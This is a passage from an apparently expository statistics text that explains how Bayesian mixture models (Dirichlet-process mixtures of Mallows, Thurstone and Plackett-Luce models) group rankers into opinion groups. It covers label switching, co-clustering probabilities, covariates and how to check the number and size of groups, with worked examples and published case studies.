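4. Do the same for every other ranker.
5. Draw new μ's for each group, and new hidden scores that respect each ranker's submitted order.

The second step averages the fit over all the values the μ's could have, given the hidden scores of the group's other members. Statisticians call this *integrating out* the group's parameters.

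The average has a simple formula because both the noise and the prior on the μ's are normal. Leave out the entities' measured traits, and let σ² be the prior variance of each μ. If a group has N_k other members, and their hidden scores for an entity add up to s, the group predicts that the ranker's hidden score for that entity follows a normal distribution with

mean = s / (N_k + 1/σ²)

variance = 1 + 1 / (N_k + 1/σ²)

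The 1 in the variance is the ranker's own noise, and the rest is uncertainty about the group's μ, so predictions are vaguer for small groups than for large ones. This is reasonable because one or two rankers don't tell us much about what a third person with the same opinion would submit. For a new group, the mean is 0 and the variance is 1 + σ².

For example, suppose σ² = 1, γ = 1, and the ranker's hidden score for an entity is −1. One group of six other rankers has an average score of +1 for it, and another group of three has an average of −1. Based on this entity alone, the ranker has a 28 percent chance of joining the six, a 59 percent chance of joining the three and a 12 percent chance of starting a new group. If twelve entities all showed the same degree of disagreement, the chance of joining the three would be 99.9 percent.

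Integrating out the μ's matters most for new groups. The program averages over all possible μ's, so the orderings that would suit a ranker always count towards the new group's fit. If it instead drew one random set of μ's for each proposed group, it would rarely draw a suitable ordering. With twelve entities, a random ordering has only a one in 479 million chance of matching a given list exactly, and even rough matches are rare. Most proposed groups would fit so badly that the ranker would stay in an unsuitable existing group.

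The program can still be slow to move rankers between groups. It draws a ranker's hidden scores to agree with their current group as far as the submitted list allows, then uses those same scores to decide whether the ranker should leave that group. It therefore needs many rounds before the memberships in its draws reflect the posterior.

### One reassignment by hand

The calculation is easier to follow in a Mallows model, where the program can compare a ranker's list directly with each group's central ordering. DPM3, a 2026 model by Zuccato and colleagues, is a Dirichlet-process mixture of Mallows models. It keeps a current central ordering and α for each occupied group, and integrates out the parameters only for a possible new group.

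For a new group, the average fit is exactly 1/n!, where n! is the number of possible orderings of n entities. A Mallows probability is exp(−α d/n) divided by the sum of such terms over all lists. Before the group has any members, each of the n! orderings is equally likely to be its centre, so the average fit is the sum of exp(−α d/n) over all centres, divided by n! and by the sum over all lists. The sum over all centres for a fixed list equals the sum over all lists for a fixed centre, so the two cancel and leave 1/n!. This is true for any α and any distance that doesn't depend on how the entities are labelled.

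Now suppose the program has the ten rankers of the running example in the right two groups, centred on ABCD and DBCA. It removes one of the four who submitted DBCA and has to decide where that ranker goes. With γ = 1 and α/n = 1 in both groups:

| Group | Size, or γ | Fit of DBCA | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, centred on ABCD | 6 | 0.0021 | 0.013 | 1% |
| Minority, centred on DBCA | 3 | 0.313 | 0.939 | 95% |
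| New group | 1 | 1/24 = 0.042 | 0.042 | 4% |

Every product should also be divided by m − 1 + γ, which is 10 here, but this doesn't affect the probabilities. The ranker will almost certainly return to the minority even though the majority is twice as large, because the minority's ordering fits the list much better.

The same calculation applies to the eleventh ranker, whose ranking, BACD, might reflect a mistake or a third opinion. BACD is at distance 1 from ABCD and 4 from DBCA. The products are 6 × 0.115 for the majority, 4 × 0.0057 for the minority and 0.042 for a new group, so the probabilities are about 91, 3 and 6 percent. Under the model, BACD is most likely ordinary variation around ABCD. The probability of this would be lower with a larger α, which makes small deviations rarer.

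### How a new group forms

A dissenter may have no existing group to return to. Suppose nine rankers submitted ABCD and are all in one group, and the tenth submitted DBCA. The majority's product is now 9 × 0.0021 = 0.019, and the new group's is still 0.042. The dissenter has a 31 percent chance of joining the nine and a 69 percent chance of being alone.

The program would find the minority in roughly the same way if it started with all ten original rankers in one group centred on ABCD. The first of the four minority rankers to move has a 69 percent chance of starting a new group. When that happens, DPM3 draws the group's α from its prior, then draws its central ordering from a Mallows distribution around the founder's list. Suppose the draws give α/n = 1 and the ordering DBCA. For the next of the four, the products are 8 × 0.0021 for the majority, 1 × 0.313 for the new group and 0.042 for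 yet another group, so this ranker has an 84 percent chance of joining the founder. The remaining two are even more likely to join the new group.

The lone dissenter's chance of forming a separate group depends heavily on γ. It falls from 69 percent to 5 percent with γ = 0.025, the value Zuccato and colleagues use in their simulations. A larger majority also lowers the chance. If 999 rankers had submitted ABCD, a single dissenter would start a new group only about 2 percent of the time, even with γ = 1, because an occasional list that far from ABCD is unsurprising among so many people.

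Longer lists have the opposite effect. With twelve entities and the same α/n, a typical member of a group disagrees with the group's central ordering on about six of the 66 pairs. A tenth ranker who disagrees with the group of nine on 18 or more pairs is more likely to form a separate group than to join them. A careless ranker could easily reach 18, so a group of one means only that the ranker's list fits none of the other groups.

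DPM3 reassigns every ranker in this way, using the latest memberships of those it has already processed. Between passes, it proposes small changes to each group's central ordering and α, and accepts or rejects them according to how well they fit the members' rankings. It completes partial lists much as Vitelli and colleagues' method does, favouring completions close to the central ordering of the ranker's current group. A ranker who gave only a few comparisons can therefore stay in one group for a long time, partly because the positions DPM3 filled in tend to match that group's ordering.

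Moving one ranker at a time also makes large rearrangements slow. In Zuccato and colleagues' run on 200 simulated rankers from four groups, the program first divided them into two groups of about a hundred each. Two more groups appeared later, and the division into four became stable after about 25,000 rounds. Stopping early would have given only two groups. It seems worthwhile to check for this by running the program from different starting points, including one with all rankers in one group and one with many small groups.

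### Why group labels can't be averaged

The program outputs a long series of draws, each with a group label for every ranker and an ordering for every group. Averaging all the orderings labelled "group 1" may combine orderings from different groups, because the labels have no fixed meaning. If we swap the labels of the two groups, moving both the members and the orderings, the model fits the rankings exactly as well as before. The program can therefore swap them during a run, which statisticians call *label switching*.

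Suppose group 1 is the ABCD camp in half of the draws and the DBCA camp in the other half, and group 2 is always the opposite. The average positions in both groups would then be 2.5 for A, 2 for B, 3 for C and 2.5 for D, so the averages would not show the split that appears in every draw.

In a finite mixture, group labels that change between draws are fairly easy to repair. After the run, a standard program can relabel the groups across draws so that they match as well as possible. This is harder in a Dirichlet-process mixture because groups also appear and disappear. DPM3 always gives a new group an unused number, so an opinion group that empties and later forms again gets a different label, and nothing in the output connects the two labels.

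The usual solution is to ask which rankers were together, without using the labels. The *co-clustering probability* of two rankers is the proportion of draws in which they belong to the same group, once we have discarded the early rounds. A small invented example with four draws shows how it works:

| | Ranker 1, ABCD | Ranker 2, ABCD | Ranker 3, BADC | Ranker 4, DBCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | group 1 | group 1 | group 1 | group 2 |
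| Draw 2 | group 2 | group 2 | group 2 | group 1 |
| Draw 3 | group 2 | group 2 | group 3 | group 1 |
| Draw 4 | group 2 | group 2 | group 4 | group 4 |

Rankers 1 and 2 share a cluster in every draw, so their co-clustering probability is 1, even though the cluster's label changes after the first draw. Rankers 1 and 4 never share a cluster. Ranker 3 is with ranker 1 in half of the draws, with ranker 4 in one draw and alone in another.

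With real data, the program calculates this number for every pair of rankers, or 2,346 pairs for the 69 orthodontists. When the numbers are displayed as a grid of shaded squares, with the rankers sorted by group, clear opinion groups appear as dark blocks along the diagonal.

The grid also filters out many temporary groups. In the ten-ranker example, each minority ranker has about a 4 percent chance of being alone after a reassignment, and each majority ranker about a 3 percent chance. Roughly a quarter of the draws will therefore have at least one ranker alone in a group. The draws will often contain three groups, but the co-clustering probabilities within each camp will still be high.

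### From draws to groups and orderings

To report an ordering for each group, the analyst needs a single division of the rankers into groups. A widely used method chooses the division closest on average to the posterior draws, measuring closeness by how much information one division gives about the other. Simpler methods treat rankers with a high co-clustering probability as close together and apply a standard clustering algorithm.

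The choice between these methods can change the result. Zuccato and colleagues applied DPM3 to ratings of 50 films by 206 users of the website MovieLens. Almost all the draws had two groups, and the grid showed two clear blocks, but the first method failed to find a meaningful division into two. Two ordinary clustering methods did find one, and they disagreed about only eight users. When two reasonable methods place someone in different groups, it is safer to report that person's group as uncertain than to accept the preferred program's answer.

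Once the division is fixed, Zuccato and colleagues can estimate the orderings without matching any labels. For each member of a reported group, they take the central ordering of the group that person was in at each draw, and pool the results. In the invented example, suppose we report rankers 1, 2 and 3 as one group. This gives twelve orderings to pool, three from each draw. Ten come from the group that contained rankers 1 and 2, and the other two come from the draws in which ranker 3 was in a different group. Draws that agree with the reported division therefore count for more than draws that break it up.

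To turn the pooled orderings into one list, Zuccato and colleagues start with the entity that has the highest posterior probability of being first. They then choose the remaining entity most likely to be first or second, and continue this way down the list. The pool also gives credible intervals for each entity's position. These intervals treat the reported groups as fixed, but they include some of the uncertainty about membership because the pool contains orderings from draws in which members were in other groups.

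Some rankers don't clearly belong to any group, and a division that assigns each ranker to exactly one group hides this. If someone had submitted BADC alongside the original ten, the program would put that person with the majority about 71 percent of the time, with the minority 17 percent and alone 12 percent, but the reported division would list them only as a member of the majority. In the simulation with 200 rankers, the true groups had 98, 37, 36 and 29 members, and the estimated ones had 98, 41, 31 and 30. The estimate recovered the four groups but put a few rankers in the wrong one, and their co-clustering probabilities showed some of the uncertainty.

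A co-clustering probability may be middling because the ranker's full list falls between two opinions, as BADC does, or because the ranker stated too few preferences to show which opinion they share. Zuccato and colleagues attribute most of the misplaced rankers in their simulations with incomplete data to the second cause. Asking the ranker for more comparisons would help in that case, but not with BADC, which is already a full list.

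### Adding what is known about the rankers

BARCM and DPM3 group rankers by their rankings alone. Surveys often also record age, sex or region, which may help to assign people with ambiguous lists to a group. These traits describe the rankers, whereas the passing statistics and dental measurements that Li and colleagues use describe the entities being ranked.

Gormley and Murphy add them to a Plackett-Luce mixture in two places. The first is the group shares, so that the prior chance of belonging to group k depends on a person's traits w_1, w_2 and so on:

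log(π_k / π_1) = β_k0 + β_k1 w_1 + β_k2 w_2 + …

The second is the strengths of the entities within a group, so that older and younger members of the same group can have different preferences. Using neither, one or both gives four models, known together as *mixture of experts* models.

The first option is easier to interpret because each group still has one ordering, and the traits only help to predict who belongs to it. With the second option, a group's ordering changes with its members' traits, so there is no single ordering to report. That can be more realistic if opinion shifts gradually with age, but the groups are then no longer opinion groups in the sense of people whose rankings vary around the same list.

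Letting the group shares depend on rankers' traits mainly affects rankers whose rankings leave their group uncertain. In the finite mixture with shares of 60 and 40 percent, the ranker who submitted BADC had an 80 percent chance of belonging to the ABCD group. If that ranker lived in the country, where only 20 percent of residents belonged to the ABCD group, the chance would fall to about 40 percent. But a ranker who submitted DBCA would still have a 94 percent chance of belonging to the DBCA group even if only 10 percent of people with the same traits did.

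Gormley and Murphy tested all four models on a survey taken a month before the 1997 Irish presidential election. Pollsters asked 1,083 prospective voters to list the five candidates in order of preference. Gormley and Murphy compared the models by the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters (lower is better). The best model had four groups, and in it age and satisfaction with the government affected the group shares but not the preferences within a group. The table gives each candidate's strength as a percentage, which is also the chance that a member of the group puts that candidate first.

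| Group | Share of voters | Banotti | McAleese | Nally | Roche | Scallon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 11 | 28 | 15 | 15 | 31 |
| 2 | 16% | 13 | 13 | 3 | 70 | 1 |
| 3 | 35% | 17 | 72 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 30% | 53 | 14 | 13 | 15 | 5 |

These groups make political sense. Scallon and McAleese, the favourites of group 1, were the conservative candidates, and Roche was a liberal. Older voters were far less likely to belong to group 2 than to group 1. Voters dissatisfied with the government had about 3.5 times the odds of belonging to group 4 rather than group 1, compared with voters who had no opinion of it, although the 95 percent interval runs from 1.07 to 11.43. Group 4 favoured Banotti, whom the main opposition party had endorsed. Group 1 has the most even strengths, so its members disagreed a good deal, and it may include some voters who didn't fit the other three groups.

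Without traits, the best model had three groups and a BIC of 8,513, against 8,491 for the four-group model in the table. The three-group model also predicted first preferences poorly. It predicted that 156 voters would put Scallon first, but only 84 did, while the four-group model predicted 88. This is good evidence for the four-group model, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the traits and how much from the additional group.

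Gormley and Murphy suggest that adding the traits split one of the original three groups into groups 2 and 4. But groups 2 and 4 contain 46 percent of the voters, while the original group contained 22 percent, so adding the traits more likely rearranged several of the groups.

Traits don't always help to predict which group a ranker belongs to. Gormley and Murphy also analysed a survey in which Americans ranked five ways of cooking a hamburger, from rare to well done, and 594 of the respondents had answered all the questions about themselves. The best model had six groups, each preferring a narrow range of cooking times, and used none of the respondents' traits, which included age, sex, ethnicity, diet and the size of their town. Its BIC was 3,677, compared with 3,722 for the best model in which the group shares depended on a trait.

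### When traits could impose groups

Eliseussen, Frigessi and Vitelli (2023), in *Rank-based Bayesian clustering via covariate-informed Mallows mixtures*, give traits a more active role. Their model, BMMx, is a finite mixture of Mallows models whose prior favours groups of people with similar traits:

prior probability of a division ∝ the product over groups of (group share)^(group size) × (similarity of the members' traits)

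The rankings then shift the division towards grouping people with similar lists, and the posterior is a compromise between the traits and the rankings. The analyst can choose how much weight to give the traits.

One application used gene activity in 1,047 breast cancer patients, treating each patient as a ranker of 49 genes. The traits included age, treatment and the activity of four other genes. BMMx and the same model without traits each divided the patients into four groups, which the researchers compared with the standard subtypes of breast cancer. BMMx misclassified 24.6 percent of the patients, and the model without traits misclassified 29.3 percent. But one of the four genes, ESR1, belongs to the standard set for identifying the subtypes, and the researchers had moved it from the rankings to the traits. The model without traits apparently did not use it, so some of the improvement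 may have come from this extra gene.

The main risk of BMMx is that it can group people by traits such as age when their opinions don't differ. Suppose ten people all submit ABCD, five of them aged 25 and five aged 60, and the analyst asks for two groups. Every division fits the rankings equally well, but the prior favours separating the people by age. The result would look like a generational divide even though all ten people agree. The two groups' orderings would be the same, which should alert a careful reader, but with short or noisy lists they could differ by chance.

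Gormley and Murphy's model is safer in this respect when the traits affect only the shares, because it predicts rankings from traits and doesn't model the traits themselves. If both groups have the same ordering and the same amount of variation, each person's list is equally probable in either group, so dividing people by age doesn't improve the fit. A one-group model would then have the better BIC.

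Irrelevant traits can also make the groups less accurate. When the researchers tested BMMx, increasing a trait's influence tended to improve accuracy if the trait was informative and reduce it if the trait was pure noise. An analyst who doesn't know whether a trait is informative can't use this result to choose how much influence to give it. Using many traits with a Dirichlet-process prior is riskier still. Eliseussen and colleagues cite earlier work in which this combination produced very large groups or groups of one, and say that they did not see the problem in BMMx, which fixes the number of groups.

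If traits are used to form the groups, a difference in traits between the groups is not independent evidence that the groups are real. The film study avoided this by leaving traits out of the clustering and comparing them afterwards. One group had 124 people with an average age of 32.1, about 30 percent of them women, and the other had 82 people with an average age of 26.0, about 12 percent of them women. DPM3 used only the ratings, so these differences could not have come from sorting people by age or sex.

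Clustering on the rankings alone first seems the better default, at least when the lists are long enough. A second analysis can then add the rankers' traits, which may be the only way to place many rankers if the lists are too short. If adding traits moves a ranker to a different group, that placement depends on the ranker's traits and shouldn't count as evidence of the group's opinion.

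## Deciding how many groups there are and how large

BARCM divided the 69 orthodontists into 24 groups. The three largest had 19, 9 and 6 members, and none of the other 21 had more than four. Reporting that orthodontists hold 24 opinions would be misleading, but it isn't obvious what to report instead. Clustering programs can place most rankers correctly and still get the number of groups wrong, so the number should be checked separately.

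### BARCM's tests with a known number of groups

Li, Yi and Liu tested BARCM on simulated data that resembled the orthodontists' rankings, with 69 rankers and 108 entities in nine sets of twelve. In one version, each ranker belonged to one of three opinion groups, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the other, all rankers shared one opinion. They varied the concentration parameter γ, which controls how readily the model starts new groups, and ran 100 simulations for each value. The *Rand index* is the share of all pairs of rankers that the model correctly puts together or keeps apart.

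| γ | Groups expected beforehand | Groups found, three true groups | Rand index | Groups found, one true group | Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/69 | 1.07 | 3.63 | 0.994 | 1.01 | 1.000 |
| 1/√69 | 1.56 | 4.16 | 0.990 | 1.03 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 4.82 | 4.67 | 0.987 | 1.06 | 0.998 |
| √69 | 18.99 | 5.75 | 0.979 | 1.22 | 0.993 |

The number expected beforehand comes from adding the rankers one at a time and summing their chances of starting a new group:

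expected groups = Σ_j γ / (j − 1 + γ), for j from 1 to m

With γ = 1 and 69 rankers, the expected number of groups under the prior is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/69, or about 4.8. Between the smallest and largest γ, this expected number rises from about 1 to 19, but the average number found when there are three true groups rises only from 3.6 to 5.7. The rankings therefore had far more influence than the prior, although the average was above three at every setting.

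The Rand index stays high because most of the extra groups can be tiny. Suppose the true groups have 35, 20 and 14 members, which makes 2,346 pairs of rankers. If the program moves one ranker out of the group of 20 and one out of the group of 14, and puts each in a separate group, it finds five groups instead of three, because a group of one counts as much as a group of 35. But only 19 + 13 = 32 pairs are wrong, so the Rand index is still 0.986.

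The results with one true group fit this explanation closely. Separating one ranker from the other 68 gets 2.9 percent of the pairs wrong, so an average of 0.22 lone rankers would give a Rand index of about 0.994, and the reported value is 0.993. If the program had instead split the rankers in half, the index would have been about 0.89.

A high Rand index is weaker evidence of a good grouping than it seems, though. With groups of 35, 20 and 14, a program that put every ranker in a separate group would score 0.63, because most pairs belong to different groups. The *adjusted* Rand index corrects for this by giving 0 for random agreement and 1 for a perfect match.

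### Why Dirichlet-process mixtures add small groups

The lone rankers come from the prior. Suppose n rankers share one opinion. The prior probability of a division into groups is proportional to the product of γ × (size − 1)! over its groups. Keeping everyone together gives γ × (n−1)!, and separating one particular ranker gives γ² × (n−2)!, which is γ/(n−1) times as large. Any of the n rankers could be the one separated, so the divisions with one lone ranker together have about γ times the prior probability of the correct division, however large n is.

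The rankings don't remove this problem. In a Mallows model with four entities, separating a ranker multiplies the fit by 1/24 divided by the probability of that ranker's list within the group. With α/n = 1, this factor is 0.13 for a ranker who submits exactly the group's ordering and about 20 for one at distance 5. Its average over the lists that the group produces is

Σ P(list) × (1/24) / P(list) = 24 × 1/24 = 1

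In a large group, the divisions with one lone ranker are therefore together about γ times as probable as the correct division, even after seeing the data. With γ = 1, the correct number of groups gets at most about half of the posterior probability, and adding rankers doesn't raise this limit.

*Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) proves a general version of this for a family of models that includes Dirichlet-process mixtures. If γ is fixed and the data come from a finite number of groups, the posterior for the number of groups never converges to the true number. The result covers essentially all models of discrete data with continuous parameters, which should include the Plackett-Luce and Thurstone models of rankings. In a simulation with four true groups, a typical posterior draw contained four large clusters and a few tiny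 ones.

Miller and Harrison argue that the main cause is how the prior distributes group sizes, rather than the fact that its expected number of groups keeps growing with the number of rankers. If 69 rankers form exactly two groups, the prior gives a 21 percent chance that one group is a single ranker and a 39 percent chance that the smaller group has at most three members. The chance that the smaller group has at least a fifth of the rankers is only 29 percent.

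The theorem applies to unlimited data, and with long lists the problem may not appear until there are extremely many rankers. For large groups, the calculation predicts an average of at least one lone ranker per draw when γ is 1, yet BARCM found only 0.06 extra groups when everyone shared an opinion. The average factor of 1 comes mostly from lists far from the group's ordering. With four entities, about 13 percent of rankers submit a list at distance 3 or more, and those lists contribute over 60 percent of the average. With 108 entities, lists that would favour separating a ranker from the group are so rare that 69 rankers will almost never produce one.

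This does not explain the simulations with three groups, where BARCM found 3.6 groups even with γ = 1/69. The sampler may be partly responsible, since it moves rankers between groups slowly and can leave a ranker in a group of one for a long time.

### Priors that allow the right number

The simplest remedy is a smaller γ. At 0.025, the divisions that put one ranker alone in a group get only about 2.5 percent as much probability as the correct one. Another remedy is to give γ its own prior, so the data can move it towards zero. Miller and Harrison suspected that this wouldn't always be enough. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) proves that it can be enough, including in cases where every fixed γ fails.

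Their main theorem requires that no observation could have come from more than one group. Rankings don't meet this condition, because the Thurstone, Plackett-Luce and Mallows models give every list some probability in every group. The theorem also requires a prior that makes large values of γ sufficiently unlikely. In one example, a gamma prior is certain to meet this second requirement if its rate is at least 38, which means an average γ of at most about 0.026 when the shape is 1. A prior on γ therefore seems sensible for rankings, but no theorem here guarantees that it will give the right number of groups.

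*CliPS* (2026), which presents a method for describing the clusters in a mixture model, also covers two alternatives. One puts a prior directly on the number of groups in the population. The other fits a finite mixture with deliberately too many groups, so that the extra ones end up with no members. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) uses the first for people who supply both rankings and ratings. In theory, its method finds the true number of groups as the sample grows.

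But that guarantee requires the right model of variation within a group, as *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) warns. If that model is wrong, the estimated number of groups can keep growing with the data. This growth is easy to miss because the posterior for the number of groups can be narrow even when it is wrong. In the gene-expression data that Cai and colleagues analysed, the posterior appears to concentrate on a few values for each fixed amount of data, but those values increase as they add more.

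*Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* finds that, in practice, Dirichlet-process mixtures and models with a prior on the number of groups often give very similar results. Summarising the posterior draws as a single division also places many lone rankers in groups. One common method, minimising Binder's loss, chooses the division that disagrees with the draws on the fewest pairs of rankers, which also gives the highest expected Rand index. If a ranker is alone in a tenth of the draws and with the same group in the rest, this method puts the ranker in that group. However, penalising wrongly joined and wrongly separated pairs unequally can change the number of groups considerably.

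None of this easily explains the orthodontists' 24 groups. BARCM found fewer than five groups on average with the same number of rankers, γ = 1, and data that followed its assumptions. The real rankings probably violate one of those assumptions, for example that all rankers are equally reliable.

### Elbow plots and information criteria

To choose the number of groups in a finite mixture, Vitelli and colleagues plot the total distance between the rankers and the centres of their groups. This total falls as the number of groups increases, and the analyst looks for an "elbow" where the improvement levels off. The two populations of ten rankers from earlier show when this works:

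| Number of groups | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance, two camps | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total distance, five lists | 20 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The elbow for the two camps is clearly at two groups, but for the five lists an analyst could defend choosing either two or three.

Zuccato and colleagues compared elbow plots with DPM3, their Dirichlet-process mixture of Mallows models. Each simulated data set had 30 entities and 100 rankers, in groups of 50, 25 and 25. In half of the data sets, each ranker listed roughly their top eight entities. In the other half, each submitted about 30 of the 435 possible pairwise comparisons.

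| Data | DPM3 found three groups | Elbow at three | Elbow elsewhere | No clear elbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 top places | 28 of 30 | 17 | 7 | 6 |
| About 30 comparisons | 26 of 30 | 10 | 11 | 9 |

When DPM3 found the right number of groups, it assigned rankers to them as accurately as a finite mixture with the number fixed at three. The average adjusted Rand index for both methods was about 0.85 with top places and 0.79 with comparisons.

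This is good evidence against relying on elbow plots, but weaker evidence that DPM3 finds the right number of groups in general. The simulated rankings came from the same kind of model that DPM3 fits, and every group had at least 25 members. The researchers also set γ to 0.025, which helps avoid extra groups but could make a small minority harder to find. They judged the finite mixtures only by elbow plots, although information criteria are a common alternative.

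The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gormley and Murphy used for the Irish election survey, removes the need to judge a plot by eye. It adds a penalty of log m for each parameter, where m is the number of rankers. With five candidates, another Plackett-Luce group needs five more parameters (four strengths and a group share). For 1,083 voters, the penalty is 5 × 6.99, or about 35. If the extra group makes each member's ballot 2.7 times as probable and leaves everyone else's unchanged, BIC falls by about 2 per member before the penalty, so the group needs at least 18 members to be worth adding.

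A small group can easily fail this test even if its members do hold a distinct opinion. In simulations, *Bayesian mixture of Plackett-Luce models for partially ranked data* (2015) found that BIC tended to choose too few groups when the true number was larger. The paper also reports that finite and Dirichlet-process mixtures of Plackett-Luce models can lead to substantially different conclusions. Because BIC tends to miss groups and Dirichlet-process mixtures tend to add them, using both gives a rough range for the number of groups.

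### Thirty-nine psychologists

Johnson and colleagues used WAND, a Dirichlet-process mixture of Plackett-Luce models that also allows for uninformative rankers, to analyse Dutch psychologists' 1968 rankings of nine areas of their field. The rankings are a useful real example because one result of the analysis is very clear and another is not.

| Number of groups | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
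|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Posterior probability | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

A single group had the highest prior probability, but the data practically rule it out. The evidence for exactly two groups is much weaker than the evidence against one, since the posterior probability of three or more is 57 percent. Dividing the posterior probabilities by the prior ones shows that the rankings favour two groups over one by a factor of at least 90, but two over three by a factor of only about 1.2.

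The model tends to add small groups, which may account for some of the probability of three or four groups. A *dendrogram*, or tree diagram, can help because it shows which psychologists belong together without fixing the number of groups. Johnson and colleagues measure the distance between two rankers as 1 minus their co-clustering probability. Each ranker starts as a separate branch. At each step, the two closest branches join, until only one remains. The height of each join shows the distance between the two branches, which is the largest distance between a ranker in one and a ranker in the other.

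Psychologists 22 and 24 join first, at a height of 0.01, so they were in the same group in about 99 percent of the draws. Psychologists 2, 3, 4, 29 and 30 have all joined by a height of 0.15, so every pair among them shared a group in at least 85 percent of the draws. The last two branches join at 0.97, so at least one pair of psychologists, one from each branch, shared a group in only 3 percent of the draws.

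Every dendrogram ends with two branches joining, even if all the rankers agree, so the final join alone isn't evidence of two groups. Large branches that form near the bottom and join only near the top are much better evidence. One unusual ranker can also make the final join high, because the join's height depends on a single pair out of 741. Counting the rankers on each side helps rule this out.

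The groups' different preferences make the split more convincing. Based on the average strengths in the two-group model, a member of the first group ranks experimental above social psychology with a probability of 93 percent, compared with 31 percent in the second group. The probabilities of ranking physiological above clinical psychology are 78 and 6 percent, respectively. The second group's strengths for cultural psychology, industrial psychology, experimental psychology and test construction are almost equal, so its ordering of those four areas means little.

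Johnson and colleagues also changed the prior probability that a ranker is informative, and still found the same two groups, with the same members. An earlier analysis with a different method had also found two groups, with top-ranked areas similar to those Johnson and colleagues found. The division into two groups therefore looks reliable, but it is still unclear whether one of them contains a further subgroup.

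### What counts as a sizable group

Li and colleagues recommend checking for "sizable" subgroups. Among the orthodontists, they count the groups of 19, 9 and 6 as sizable and those with fewer than five members as too small. No cutoff can suit every purpose, because a group may be large enough to affect a decision but too small for a reliable estimate of its ordering.

Even if we knew every hidden score in the Thurstone model, six rankers would give each entity's underlying score a standard error of about 0.41. The difference between two entities would have a standard error of 0.58, so we couldn't reliably order entities whose scores differ by less than about 1.1. With 19 rankers, that threshold falls to about 0.6. A group of two or three may hold a real opinion, but its estimated ordering will mostly reflect those particular people's lists.

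A group's share of the sample also only estimates its share of the population. If the 69 orthodontists were a random sample, the group of 19 would represent 28 percent of the population (95 percent confidence interval 18 to 39 percent), and the group of six would represent 9 percent (4 to 18 percent). These intervals ignore uncertainty about who belongs to each group, and invited experts are not a random sample.

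Small samples can also miss a minority completely. BARCM put all 13 football experts in one group, but a random panel of 13 has a 25 percent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 10 percent of experts. For a 95 percent chance of including at least five members, an analyst needs the following numbers of rankers:

| Group's share of the population | Rankers needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 44 |
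| 10% | 89 |
| 5% | 181 |

The model may not separate a group even when the sample includes some of its members. Suppose the majority all submit ABCD and the dissenters all submit DBCA, and we use a Dirichlet-process mixture of Mallows models with γ = 1 and α/n = 1. If we compare only a single group with a split into these two, the split becomes more probable once there is one dissenter among 10 rankers, four among 100 or 22 among 1,000. The required share falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent, but the required number rises because a large majority will occasionally produce such lists by chance. More dissenters would be needed if their lists differed from each other or were closer to the majority's.

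It seems best to choose the minimum group size before fitting the model, based on the decision the rankings will inform. Choosing it afterwards makes it too easy to include a convenient group or leave out an awkward one. For example, a funder who needs to know whether at least a tenth of applicants object to a priority can set the minimum at 10 percent and collect enough rankings to detect a group of that size.

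### A procedure for checking the groups

With a cutoff in place, an analyst can check the groups in six steps:

1. Run the program from several starting points. Compare the co-clustering probabilities as well as the number of groups, since two runs can both find three groups with different members. If the runs disagree, they probably need to be longer.

2. Repeat the analysis with several priors. For a Dirichlet-process mixture, γ could be 1/m, 1/√m and 1, along with a version that estimates γ. Calculate the expected number of groups for each fixed value, so that it's clear what the prior assumed. A group that keeps roughly the same members throughout is more credible than one that appears only when γ is large.

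3. Fit another model of variation within groups, and refit the original model to random halves of the rankers. If the full data give many more groups than the halves do, the model may be using extra groups to correct a poor fit. Real small groups can also be missing from the halves, so the analyst should look at whether the large groups break up.

4. Simulate rankings from the fitted model and compare them with the real ones. This is a *posterior predictive check*. For every psychologist, Johnson and colleagues found that the submitted list was more probable than at least about 65 percent of the 362,880 possible orderings. WAND could therefore account for each list, but a model with a different number of groups might pass the same test.

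5. Predict rankings that the model hasn't seen. Leave out some rankers, fit models with different numbers of groups to the rest, and compare the probabilities they give to the missing lists.

6. Estimate the size of each group from all the draws. Adding up one ranker's co-clustering probabilities with everyone, including that ranker, gives the average size of the ranker's group without using any labels. The sizes in individual draws show how uncertain this average is.

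For the fourth step, it helps to simulate from a one-group model as well and check a feature that a split would change. In the ten-ranker example, the best one-group Mallows model has α/n of about 0.49, and the probability that it would produce ten lists with at most two different orderings is below two in a million. Real rankers seldom submit identical lists, so a better feature for most data is the drop in total distance from adding a second central list. If the real drop is larger than almost all the simulated ones, one group with ordinary variation is a poor explanation.

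The fifth step works well for detecting when a model has too few groups. If we leave out each of the ten rankers in turn, a two-group Mallows model with α/n = 1 gives the missing lists a geometric mean probability of about 0.14. The best one-group model gives them about 0.05, hardly better than the 0.042 from guessing at random. The test is less useful for detecting unnecessary groups, because an extra third group with very few members would barely change the predictions.

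The comparison also has to include different numbers of groups. Zuccato and colleagues removed one preference from each of the 206 film viewers and tried to predict it. DPM3 and a finite mixture both assigned the correct answer an average probability of 0.68. The finite mixture had two groups and DPM3 had also inferred two, so we learn little from the result about whether two was the right number. The elbow plot for the same viewers could have supported two, six or eight groups.

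## Telling a minority opinion from unreliable ranking

An unusual list may come from a careful ranker with a different opinion or from what Zhu and colleagues call a "spam ranker", whose list contains almost no information. The best clue in the rankings themselves is whether the unusual lists agree with one another.

### Agreement among dissenters

Suppose that all rankers have the same ordering in mind and make independent errors. Careful rankers order each pair of entities correctly with probability p, and careless ones with a lower probability q, which is still above one half. Two rankers disagree on a pair when exactly one of them is wrong, so the chance of disagreement is

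- 2q(1 − q) for two careless rankers
- q(1 − p) + p(1 − q) for a careless and a careful ranker

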